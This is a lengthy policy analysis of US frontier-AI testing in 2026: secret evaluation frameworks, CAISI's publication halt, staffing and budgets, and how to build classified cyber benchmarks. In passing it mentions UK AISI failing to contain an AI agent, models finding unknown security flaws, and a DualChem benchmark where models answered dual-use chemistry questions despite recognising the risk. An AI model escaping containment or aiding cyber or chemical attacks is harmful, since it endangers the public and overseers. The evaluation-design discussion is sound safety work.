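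Even a short description from officials, revealing no exploits, would have settled an argument in June about which models the order covered. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that the order was meant only for models with a step change in cyber ability, such as Mythos, not for updates such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. Mowshowitz read the order differently, and he considered Opus 4.8 a substantial advance over 4.7 in cyber ability, though far short of Mythos.

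### The results

If the government reported that one model was by far the best at attacking power stations, attackers would know which one to buy or steal. A test report may also describe a weakness in a model's safeguards that the developer has not yet fixed. These are good reasons to delay a report or cut parts of it, but the administration went further.

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the administration put the order into effect. The instruction came amid worries that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays these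 details.

Some officials also believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry over responsibilities may have played a part. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but this did not explain why one of them had to stop publishing.

The halt also covered public reports like CAISI's on DeepSeek's models, which had been useful to the administration. The latest of these had come out on 1 May. On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He praised the NSA's expertise and supported its role, but argued that open findings help researchers outside government and that the DeepSeek reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in the models. He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish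 as much of it as possible.

His example is a good one because anyone, including the Chinese government, can download DeepSeek's models and test them. Keeping a report on them secret therefore mostly withholds the findings from American customers. The request seems to have had little effect, since the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

For American models, the benefit of secrecy depends on what others publish. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber rating, and UK AISI published how often, how fast and at what cost GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network. An attacker choosing a model can read both. Keeping an American report secret would therefore withhold little from attackers unless the NSA had found something the others missed.

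Hammond would split the report into a public part and a confidential annex. He would base the core of the work at CAISI, which he considers transparent by design because it belongs to a standards agency. CAISI could also guard against the security agencies expanding their own role. The NSA would still take part, and its secrets would go in the annex. In the example of the hundred programs, the public part would give the score, the number of tasks, the effort put into elicitation and the conclusion, while the annex would name the unfixed flaw. Mowshowitz also wants CAISI in charge because he expects a spy agency to put its own needs first. He would be most alarmed if even the developers could not see their results.

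This seems to be the best available arrangement, but a civilian agency is transparent only as long as its superiors let it publish. Hammond wrote just after Trump signed the order, and the publication halt followed a week later. Whoever decides what belongs in the annex can also move almost anything there. Hammond's plan would need some protection for the public part, such as a legal duty to publish it.

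There is also a commercial argument for publishing. Hammond fears that having a spy agency review models before release could reduce trust in American AI in Europe and elsewhere, and Hickok expects that very few foreign governments would accept the NSA as a certifier. A German buyer who knows only that a model was tested in secret cannot tell whether the NSA found it safe or just useful to the agency.

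### Which models the government has tested

Developers treat their unreleased models as trade secrets. Competitors who learned that the NSA was testing one could estimate when it would be released, and foreign spies could infer that it was worth stealing. Most of these reasons for secrecy no longer apply once the model goes on sale. If the test stays secret after that, nobody outside can ask for the result or find out whether officials delayed the model. VandeHei compares the NSA's review of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and finds it unclear why officials keep it hidden.

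Ball has a wider objection to this kind of secrecy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from June 2026, he calls the NSA excellent at cyber security but fears a future in which the government controls access to frontier models and the public does not know what exists. He considers this a danger to civil liberties under any president. He also argues that secrecy leads to worse decisions, because a society works out how to handle a new technology through many people thinking about it at once, and a few busy officials improvising in private lose that help. Attackers can benefit from many people thinking at once too, so his argument supports publishing rules and results more than publishing tasks.

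Ball was about to join OpenAI to lead a team on frontier AI policy. OpenAI would benefit from predictable rules and from weaker government control over releases. But it later saw the framework while smaller rivals did not, so more openness would take away an advantage. Stan (2026) makes the same point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

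The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August 2026, and sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices on 1 September. It wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models, but objects that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, and to which customers, without outside oversight.

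The first response, 132 pages long, came within two weeks, but officials had blacked out nearly all of it (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The pages did show that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been part of the discussions. Later in September, the group narrowed its request and the two sides reached an agreement. But the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

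The refusal came in a letter of 30 October with an index of the documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small site that follows AI lawsuits, describes the index. The government had found 30 records with 60 pages in total, and it withheld every page:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dates from 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber security information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice.
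- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security dates from 24 May. It includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the government withheld it on the last of these grounds alone.
- The other 28 records are emails to AI companies, plus one letter, sent between 25 June and 17 September. They name the "trusted partners" cleared to use a covered model before its release. Here the government cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality, because it had drawn the names from the companies' customer lists.

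Some reasons for secrecy are better than others. A business with early access to a powerful model is a target for thieves, so there is a fair case for hiding the partners' names. It's much harder to see how an attacker could use the legal basis for the framework. Governments can state which law they are acting under without releasing their lawyers' advice, which they often keep private.

The seven-page framework is the most puzzling case. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and the national security exemption covers only properly classified information. But Axios had reported in August that the framework was unclassified, and the White House had shown it to several companies. Officials may have classified it later, or some passages may always have been classified. Outsiders cannot tell, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's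 grounds.

The index still inadvertently shows that for twelve weeks, starting the day before the limited release of GPT-5.6, officials were writing to AI companies about who could have early access. It is the best official evidence of the kind of control over access that Ball had warned about.

### Secrets that begin inside companies

The debate about the order was mostly about secrets that the government holds and developers lack, but in the cryptography episode of 2026 the developers had the secrets. Cryptography uses mathematics to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing their unreleased models' abilities in this field when their researchers found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the companies wrote that the weaknesses are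 in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers as well.

The tasks in such a test hardly need secrecy, because most widely used cryptographic methods are public and experts gain confidence in them by trying to break them. The results are dangerous, however, because a rival who learns only that a certain method has a weakness knows where to look. The two companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop such attacks.

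American classification rules apply to information the government owns, produces or controls, so a discovery inside a company is not classified merely because it is dangerous. The companies chose to report their discoveries promptly, and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They did not first have to learn of a secret flaw from an agency's files, and the agencies could not have written a test for a weakness they did not know about. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work from the companies, which are responsible for their own security.

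The secret was kept from the summer until 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the cryptography and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate warning, the NSA called the discoveries and the progress of quantum computing a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

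The two statements are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers had no details to help them judge how worried to be. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still urged businesses to move quickly to newer methods. More worryingly, VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Outside cryptographers cannot check how much that would take, because they don't know what the models found.

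This is nevertheless one of the better cases for keeping results secret. Defenders need to switch to post-quantum cryptography whichever method has the weakness, so the government could give them useful advice without revealing the details. Trump had already signed a separate order in June to speed up that switch. By contrast, a hospital can't fix a flaw in its software until someone tells it or the software's maker what is wrong.

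The delay still did harm. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so every month under the old methods adds to what they may eventually read. An earlier warning would have persuaded some organisations to start sooner, but it would not have protected them at once, because switching encryption methods is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, expect to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027.

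The administration asked the companies to pause this research, which would have limited the testing itself, and it is unclear whether all of them complied. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argued that such tests give defenders time to act by finding weaknesses early. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. If she is right, a pause would mainly reduce the chance that the government hears about the next weakness first.

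## Whether government has the technical staff to build the tests

Classifying more of a test reduces the number of people who can work on it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 did not explain how the NSA or CISA would staff its classified testing. Testing also requires people who know how to get a language model to hack, a skill an agency may lack even if it employs hundreds of excellent hackers.

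### The skills a test needs

The test using a hundred small programs with planted flaws requires knowledge of the threat, machine-learning engineering, elicitation, statistics and secure operations. The US government has some expertise in each, but much more in some than in others, and it is spread across different parts of government. Much of the public evidence comes from *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 study by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), which interviewed current and former officials and consulted outside experts.

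The government's greatest strength is its knowledge of the threat. The NSA defends sensitive American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it has experience of both attack and defence. The Energy Department's national laboratories work on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers. When Anthropic wanted to recognise conversations about nuclear weapons, the department's weapons agency drew up the list of warning signs.

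Machine-learning engineering is the work of getting a model to run in a test, such as connecting it to tools, finding enough chips and repairing the software when it fails halfway through. The laboratories are fairly well placed for this work. They host a supercomputer that can do a billion billion calculations a second, and in 2025 they had access to some of OpenAI's models through a partnership. One person LawAI interviewed thought that the laboratories were less short of staff than other agencies and had more expertise than people realised, though they too found it hard to recruit. CAISI had slightly over 20 staff at the time, including specialists in machine learning, cyber security and biosecurity, and another interviewee called it the government's leading group for assessing AI.

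Skill at elicitation is harder to find in government. Developers' engineers practise it every day on their own models, often before anyone else has seen them. CAISI gets some practice because developers send it versions with fewer safeguards, but it has each model for only a limited time.

Statistics is probably the easiest of these skills to hire. CAISI sits inside NIST, whose purpose is measurement, and a competent statistician who could see the secret benchmark would soon notice if five of its tasks were variations on one flaw. Government also has experience with secure operations, since the NSA and the laboratories have run classified computers for decades. But containing an AI agent is a newer problem, and UK AISI failed at it in July 2026 even though its security team was watching its networks.

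LawAI's interviewees said that experts with deep knowledge of both AI and another relevant field were exceedingly rare. The cyber agencies had many good cyber specialists but few who also understood AI, and one interviewee saw an acute shortage of people able to manage projects that combine the two. In biology, the same interviewee described a steady loss of such people from government, though some remained at NIST and the laboratories.

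An agency can instead pair a hacker with a machine-learning engineer. LawAI objects that specialists need longer to develop a shared technical language than a crisis would allow. That is a serious problem in an emergency, but less so when building a test. UK AISI and SpecterOps spent five months on Zero Energy, which is long enough for two specialists to learn to understand each other.

The NSA runs an AI Security Center, but LawAI could not estimate how much AI talent the agency has because its work is secret. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department had trouble identifying its own AI workforce, and LawAI's interviewees knew of no full list of AI security experts with clearances. Some of the shortage may therefore be a failure to find people the government already employs.

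### Pay and the wait for a clearance

Federal pay scales stop at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even mid-level AI specialists, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The best-paid researchers at frontier developers earn millions of dollars a year. Someone earning $1 million who joined the government for a year would give up at least $750,000.

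The administration accepts that this is a problem. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wants CAISI to recruit highly talented people for "tours of duty", in which they work in government for a limited time and then return to their careers.

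LawAI expects government to have less difficulty recruiting researchers at nonprofits, who often earn less than company staff and want to serve the public, and doctoral students, who don't yet have shares to lose. Conflict of interest rules may also require company employees to sell their shares or stay out of the work, and few people would sell shares in a fast-growing company for a few months' service. An engineer who owns shares in OpenAI, for example, stands to gain from a favourable evaluation of its models or an unfavourable one of Anthropic's.

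LawAI found that even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A secret clearance usually takes several months more, and a top secret clearance with access to intelligence sources can take six months to over a year. If these steps ran one after another, an engineer approached by the NSA on the day Trump signed the order could start secret work between March and December 2027, or later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within six months of that day. The departments can't have met their 60-day deadline with new recruits, so they must have relied on people who already had clearances.

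The rules also exclude many good candidates. Past drug use can disqualify people or put them off applying, which LawAI thinks matters especially in Silicon Valley. The citizenship requirement reduces the pool further, because most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI training were born abroad. LawAI concludes that much of the country's best AI talent cannot help in a classified emergency. This somewhat overstates the loss, because immigrants who become citizens can apply, but the loss is probably still large.

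### Cuts, dismissals and resignations

The Trump administration cut the staff of CISA, one of the three bodies responsible for the benchmark, by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, the Brennan Center reports. A January 2026 spending bill set CISA's budget at $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than before, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). Lawmakers also instructed CISA to keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties, according to Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026). The White House later proposed cutting another $700 million.

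Money alone would not make CISA a good tester of AI models. Even after the cut, its budget is 260 times what Congress gives CAISI. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, notes that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the model's release. Without access, CISA's staff can hardly learn to test it.

The NSA has largely escaped such cuts. In April 2025 the administration fired its director, General Timothy Haugh, and removed his deputy, Wendy Noble, according to two senior Democrats in Congress (cited in Michigan Public, 2025). The Brennan Center fears this purge could weaken the agency's ability to coordinate the testing. It may have done so, but Haugh and Noble didn't write test tasks, and their removal is poor evidence about the skill of the engineers below them. The Treasury, the third body, knows how attackers threaten banks, but in the Brennan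 Center's view it lacks the expertise to lead the government's whole approach to AI risks.

CAISI, by contrast, has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was out after four days. Accounts differ on why. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried in Hindustan Times, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, which some officials attributed to its feud with Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the Commerce Department's account that Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the department selected someone else.

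Chris Fall resigned as director in July after three months, the department confirmed to Axios. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts him as the third testing chief the administration lost in about a year. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

The director negotiates with developers for access and argues for the centre inside the government, but doesn't build tests, and the centre's staff kept working through all of this. The treatment of Burns may also have discouraged other recruits. Nearly all the people who know most about elicitation have worked for a developer, and they have now seen that a past job at the wrong company can end a government career within a week.

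The centre has also lost expertise below the director. Paul Christiano, its head of safety from 2024, left that post in 2026 and is now only an adviser, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. In October, CNA reported that the White House planned to take three senior officials from the centre. That would have removed more than a tenth of the staff if the centre was still about as small as in LawAI's study.

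### The quality of the small team

The people who remain have a good reputation. Transformer reports a widespread view that the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, though the only person it named was Christiano. In early 2025 Dean Ball also credited the centre with "outstanding technical talent" in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. He wrote the piece because the centre had nearly lost these staff. The government's personnel office had suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and easy to dismiss. Almost everyone at the new institute was on probation, but the dismissals did not happen there.

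Developers praise the centre too. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had talked to officials about the importance of preserving the centre's power. This praise is weaker evidence than the centre's results, because a company might well prefer testing by a friendly civilian body that has no authority to testing by an intelligence agency. The best public example of those results is the centre's attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which required the combination of skills that LawAI's interviewees found so rare.

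Twenty such people can do excellent work on a few models, but they can't also cover cyber attacks, biology, chemistry, foreign models and agent security in depth while several developers release new models every few months.

### Ten million dollars, or fifteen

Reports of the centre's budget differ because some include money from outside the annual appropriation. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives this figure. Transformer gives about $15 million because it spreads a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund over two years and adds half of it to the appropriation.

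The fund pays to improve federal agencies' technology. In July 2024 it awarded a combined $13.8 million to the Energy and Commerce departments, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). MeriTalk reports that $10 million of this was for the AI Safety Institute. Transformer is presumably counting the same award. If so, the higher figure depends on the centre still spending the money two years later.

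The sources also disagree about whether the centre has to repay the money. Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman, called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, but Transformer calls it a loan. Repaying all of it would cost the centre a full year's appropriation. Either way, the money is temporary, so it is safer to spend it on equipment or a short project than on permanent staff. Stevens and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, had asked Congress for another $10 million in the regular budget and did not get it.

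Private evaluators now operate on a larger scale than the centre. METR raised $71 million in commitments in six months, seven times the centre's annual appropriation. METR also got free model use during the Hugging Face investigation, which would have cost the centre 4% of its annual appropriation in less than a week.

IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. That is about $457,000 per person, slightly less than the centre gets now if it still has a little over 20 people and only its $10 million. The proposal would therefore create much the same kind of organisation at eight or nine times the size. Salaries of up to $250,000 would leave at least $200,000 per person for benefits, computing and everything else. Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million.

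### What Britain gets for more money

Britain already spends about this much. The Associated Press says UK AISI's budget is eight times the American centre's, based on an American budget of $10 million, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer says UK AISI receives almost six times as much as the American centre, based on an American budget of $15 million, which implies a little under $90 million.

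UK AISI also has more than three times the staff, so having almost six times the money lets it spend up to nearly twice as much per person. The totals don't show how much goes on higher salaries, but the extra money could fund both better pay and outside help, such as the SpecterOps specialists who worked on Zero Energy. Running the finished test cost only about $2,000 for all of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts, so most of the expense must have been the five months of skilled work before the first attempt.

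In September 2025 UK AISI also took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Someone with that background knows what the intelligence services can offer and whom to ask for it. Jade Leung's second job as the prime minister's AI adviser gives the institute a similar link to the head of government. The American centre, by contrast, gets its threat specialists mainly through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members still work for other agencies and can return to their usual duties there when needed.

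The United States could copy some of this easily. Congress could match the British budget for less than a thirtieth of what CISA gets, and the Commerce Department could appoint a director from the NSA. But more money would not by itself raise the limit on federal salaries or speed up security clearances. Special hiring rules may help a little. A Senate bill would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035, according to the unofficial summary in congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

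Transformer warns that copying the British model may not work, partly because the two governments work differently. Stability may be the hardest part to copy. A researcher deciding whether to leave a company for government needs some confidence that the job will exist in a year and that her findings will matter. Since April 2026, the American centre has lost two directors and the right to publish its assessments. Until that changes, a larger budget would probably attract fewer people than it should.

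### Calling in experts for a crisis

LawAI studied how the government could bring in AI experts within days or weeks during an emergency, such as an attack on the power grid through a compromised AI system. It concluded that most of the necessary expertise is outside government and that the existing rules are too slow to bring it in. The study covers a narrower problem than building tests.

Private companies have the largest concentration of AI experts. Frontier developers employ hundreds of safety and security researchers with experience of the newest models. Universities have deep theoretical knowledge, but their experts are scattered and less used to working under pressure. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research have small numbers of people with unusual skills. LawAI considers federally funded research and development centres the easiest to call on, because many of their staff already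 have security clearances. These centres are privately run bodies, such as RAND, that work for government sponsors. LawAI doesn't think they have enough AI experts to meet the need alone.

These findings are informed estimates, because companies are reluctant to disclose who works for them on what, the field changes within months, and several of the study's points about particular agencies come from a single interviewee. But the broad conclusion that most AI experts work outside government is hardly in doubt, and the pay figures suggest the same.

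LawAI examined three legal routes for hiring such people without an open competition. All three allow occasional work, so an agency could hire and clear someone in advance, then call on them only when it needs them.

| Route | Advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the expert's home organisation can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier developers |
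| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Open to company staff | The expert may not do work that regular employees already do |
| Schedule A appointment, an exception to normal hiring rules | Allows a wider range of work | No cost-sharing, so a company researcher may face a large pay cut |

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps of AI experts from companies, universities and nonprofits. Members would get clearances in advance and train together, and their regular jobs would be protected as military reservists' jobs are. LawAI thinks this is the only one of its six proposals that might be enough on its own. The other five would have agencies list the experts they already have, put emergency clauses in contracts, gain a new authority to hire from companies, speed up clearances, and employ recruiters who can recognise AI skill. Such recruiters matter because a standard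 government filter would reject some independent researchers who do good work but have only a bachelor's degree.

The government can recruit quickly when it tries. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in a single campaign. But some of them have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave, so it may be harder to keep such people than to hire them.

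A reserve corps could be useful for classified testing as well as for emergencies. Cleared reservists could work on elicitation during the government's 30 days with a covered model. They would not help much with building the tests, which takes months. LawAI's conflict of interest rules also don't fully cover the problem with using reservists from companies. An OpenAI engineer who helped write the NSA's secret tasks would still know them when he returned to training models, so the test set would no longer be private from his company.

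### What to hire, borrow and buy

The government most needs permanent staff who understand the threat and who can run tests securely. It already has people who understand the threat, and it can't buy that knowledge elsewhere because it depends on the government's own secrets. Secure operations need permanent staff because someone has to watch every run and have the authority to stop it. Statisticians are also worth hiring, since NIST can employ them at ordinary government salaries and their knowledge stays useful for decades.

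Government is better off borrowing experts in elicitation, since methods that worked on last year's model may be outdated. Tours of duty in government suit this work well, as do temporary assignments of government staff to developers. IFP proposes placing CAISI staff inside frontier companies, where they would learn how developers work with their newest models. The placements would need rules to keep staff from growing too close to the companies.

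Borrowing experts creates conflicts of interest. Christiano, who still advises the centre, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and on the committee that governs safety and security at the company. The centre can benefit from what he knows about AI, but it should not ask him to judge an OpenAI model.

Contractors, and increasingly AI, can do much of the machine-learning engineering. Ball predicted in early 2025 that models would take over some of the work of building evaluations and make it cheaper. In the Zero Energy runs, the models built and repaired their own tools, so they could presumably help testers write practice tasks and checkers. Their help would ease the shortage of engineers, but the government would have more tasks to check. It would also be unwise to have a model write the secret test it will later take.

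The government needs enough expertise to judge the quality of a test, no matter who builds it. Suppose a contractor delivers the hundred small programs and ten are faulty, perhaps because nobody could solve them. An engineer who worked through 20 chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty program. If only three were faulty, the chance would fall to about 49%. She also has to be skilled enough to solve the tasks, because otherwise she couldn't tell a faulty one from one that is too hard for her.

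Government staff should also be able to run a model on the test with their own tools. If the contractor reports a score of 20 and the staff get 45, the contractor's elicitation was weak. The staff should read some full records for signs of cheating, and a statistician should check how many of the tasks are truly independent. These checks require at least one person with each skill and some time with the model, but far fewer people than building the test would. CAISI's small team could probably do them for several contracts a year.

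The NSA may also have people who can build these tests, but nobody outside the agency can confirm it. IFP proposes making CAISI the government's centre for AI expertise and evaluation, with the NSA supplying data on how well AI performs in the NSA's own codebreaking and hacking. Executive Order 14409 does not give CAISI that leading role.

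## Commissioning outside organisations to build tests for classified use

Checking a test takes far fewer skilled people than building one, so a government agency could pay an outside organisation to build tests for it. Government staff with security clearance would then add secret material to the tests and run them. The outside organisation would never see the additions, and it would learn the results only if the agency chose to share them.

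Some versions would give outside organisations more of the work. Scale AI, which sells training data and tests to AI developers and governments, proposes in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) that outside evaluators build the tests, run them and report to the government. The government would choose which dangers to test for and interpret the results. This could work well for unclassified tests. For classified tests, the evaluators would need cleared staff and a secure facility, and government staff would get no practice at elicitation.

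IFP's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025) proposes an office that would commission tests instead of building them. About ten programme managers, working inside an agency such as NIST, would look for gaps, invite bids and consider unsolicited proposals from researchers. They would commission five evaluations in a one-year pilot. The plan is meant to advance science, for example in predicting which drugs will succeed in clinical trials, and the office would publish scores on a leaderboard to draw researchers to the problem. A leaderboard would not suit secret tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking into hospitals, because developers should not be encouraged to compete on them. The useful part of the plan is the staffing, because CAISSI could more easily find ten people who can write a good contract for a test than the much larger team it would need to build five tests itself.

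### One test from start to finish

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into hospital patient-record software. It first writes an unclassified brief for bidders. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what a test of a dangerous ability should specify, including the harm, the attacker, the attacker's existing tools and the obstacle the model would remove. Here the obstacle might be writing the attack code. The handover fails if the agency reveals too little. For example, if it fears flaws in bedside monitors but mentions only "hospital systems", the contractor may write 80 tasks about websites.

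The contractor's engineers, who have no security clearances, build software that starts a sealed machine, gives the model its instructions and tools, records what it does and checks whether the attack worked. They also write 80 tasks using old flaws that software makers have already fixed. People can work on these tasks without a clearance, but the team publishes only ten as samples and keeps the other 70 out of models' training data. Every task consists of a program, instructions and a checker, so cleared staff can later swap in a secret program without rewriting everything else.

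The software may not work once it is moved to a secure facility. If it downloads a component each time it starts, for example, it won't start on computers with no internet connection. The agency's security staff also have to inspect the code before admitting it and after each update. A new model with an unfamiliar interface might require an update during the 30 days the government has with a covered model.

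Cleared experts then write 20 tasks using secret flaws. If the software crashes, the experts can't send the contractor the error report, because it may describe the secret program. They can try to reproduce the crash with an open task and send that report instead. It would be safer for the contractor to employ two or three cleared engineers, who could also attempt the secret tasks to check that the tasks are solvable.

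Next, the agency and the contractor check whether open scores predict secret ones. The agency runs several older models on all 100 tasks, which can include open-weight models that it can install in the facility without permission. It then tells the contractor how well the two sets of scores agreed, which reveals nothing about the flaws. It is encouraging if five models rank in the same order on both sets, because unrelated scores would produce the same order only about once in 120 times.

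The sizes of the scores are harder to compare. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% on both sets of tasks. With 80 open tasks and 20 secret ones, chance alone could plausibly make its two scores differ by as much as 24 percentage points. Testing more models helps only partly, because they all attempt the same 20 secret tasks, which may be unusually hard or easy.

A good match among older models may also not hold for a new one. If the new model learned about the old flaws in training, its open score will be too high. It may also have an ability the older models lacked. For example, the two Astra models did original security research in UK AISI's Zero Energy range, an ability that an open test of known flaws might have missed. The agency should therefore repeat the check with each generation of models and never use an open score in place of the secret test when the result matters.

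When the new model arrives, the contractor tunes the tools on the open tasks, and cleared staff then use the same settings on the secret ones. With only 20 secret tasks, the agency can distinguish a weak model from a very strong one, but not a model that scores 55% from one that scores 65%.

The last handover is the public summary. The two sides should agree on its contents before the first run, because officials who have seen an embarrassing result may find reasons to leave it out. The summary could give the open score, the number of secret tasks, the computing power used and whether the model passed the threshold. An agency's superiors can still block it, as the White House blocked CAISI's reports in June 2026. The contract could partly guard against this by letting the contractor publish the open scores after a fixed delay.

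The open tasks might also help developers plan. De Mooy suggests that officials could keep their benchmarks classified but publish a screen, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether they face review. The open tasks could serve as that screen for as long as scores on them predict the secret scores.

### The price of an unpublished flaw

Hard cyber tasks are expensive to build. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to make a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark using serious, unpublished security flaws. Its head, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would require buying the flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of what Congress gives the US centre in a year.

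The labour could cost about as much. IFP estimates that TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work for AI agents, took 3,000 hours of work worth nearly $1 million. If the hospital test needed as much labour, it would cost $2 million to $3 million in total, not counting computing, cleared staff or the secure facility. IFP would budget $5 million per evaluation, which seems about right for a test of this kind. Its pilot of five evaluations would cost $50 million, with half going to staff, workshops and outside experts.

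Halving the standard error of the secret score would take 80 flaws instead of 20, which would cost $4 million to $8 million at the same prices. Flaws also need replacing once software makers fix them, and replacing five of the 20 within a year would cost another $250,000 to $500,000.

An agency that already knows of suitable flaws can avoid these purchases, which is a strong practical reason to divide the work. Using the agency's flaws also means the contractor doesn't have to choose between telling the software's maker about a flaw, which would get it fixed and remove much of the task's value, and leaving hospitals exposed to preserve a test. The agency faces the same choice, but it has more authority to make it than a company does. Using flaws it already knows also has a drawback for the agency, because each one it puts in a test becomes known to more people.

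AI may lower the price. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. This is plausible, since GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers and mobile phones during Irregular's tests. But letting a model search for flaws on the live internet risks another incident like those of July 2026. A test made of flaws that Astra can find would also be a poor measure of a model with different strengths.

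### DualChem, a chemistry test made with government help

The closest public example of a commissioned test is DualChem, which Scale published on 28 October 2026 after working with the US centre. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark from a research agreement that the two signed in February 2025. Under this kind of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not money, so the government helped shape DualChem without buying it. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Government specialists also advised on its scope and question categories.

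DualChem has 600 questions on laboratory chemistry, including designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, because the same answer could help an honest researcher or someone making a poison. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of how to synthesise a protein, a process that can produce good or bad materials.

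Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and 48% with one, a large improvement that still only brought them to roughly the level of an average model working alone. If they were using one of the best models, they might have done better by copying its answers.

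The models often recognised that a question was dual-use and then answered it anyway. Sehwag expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Answering an ambiguous question can be reasonable, because most people who ask it are probably students or chemists. The findings are therefore stronger evidence of inconsistent risk judgement than of models often helping poisoners.

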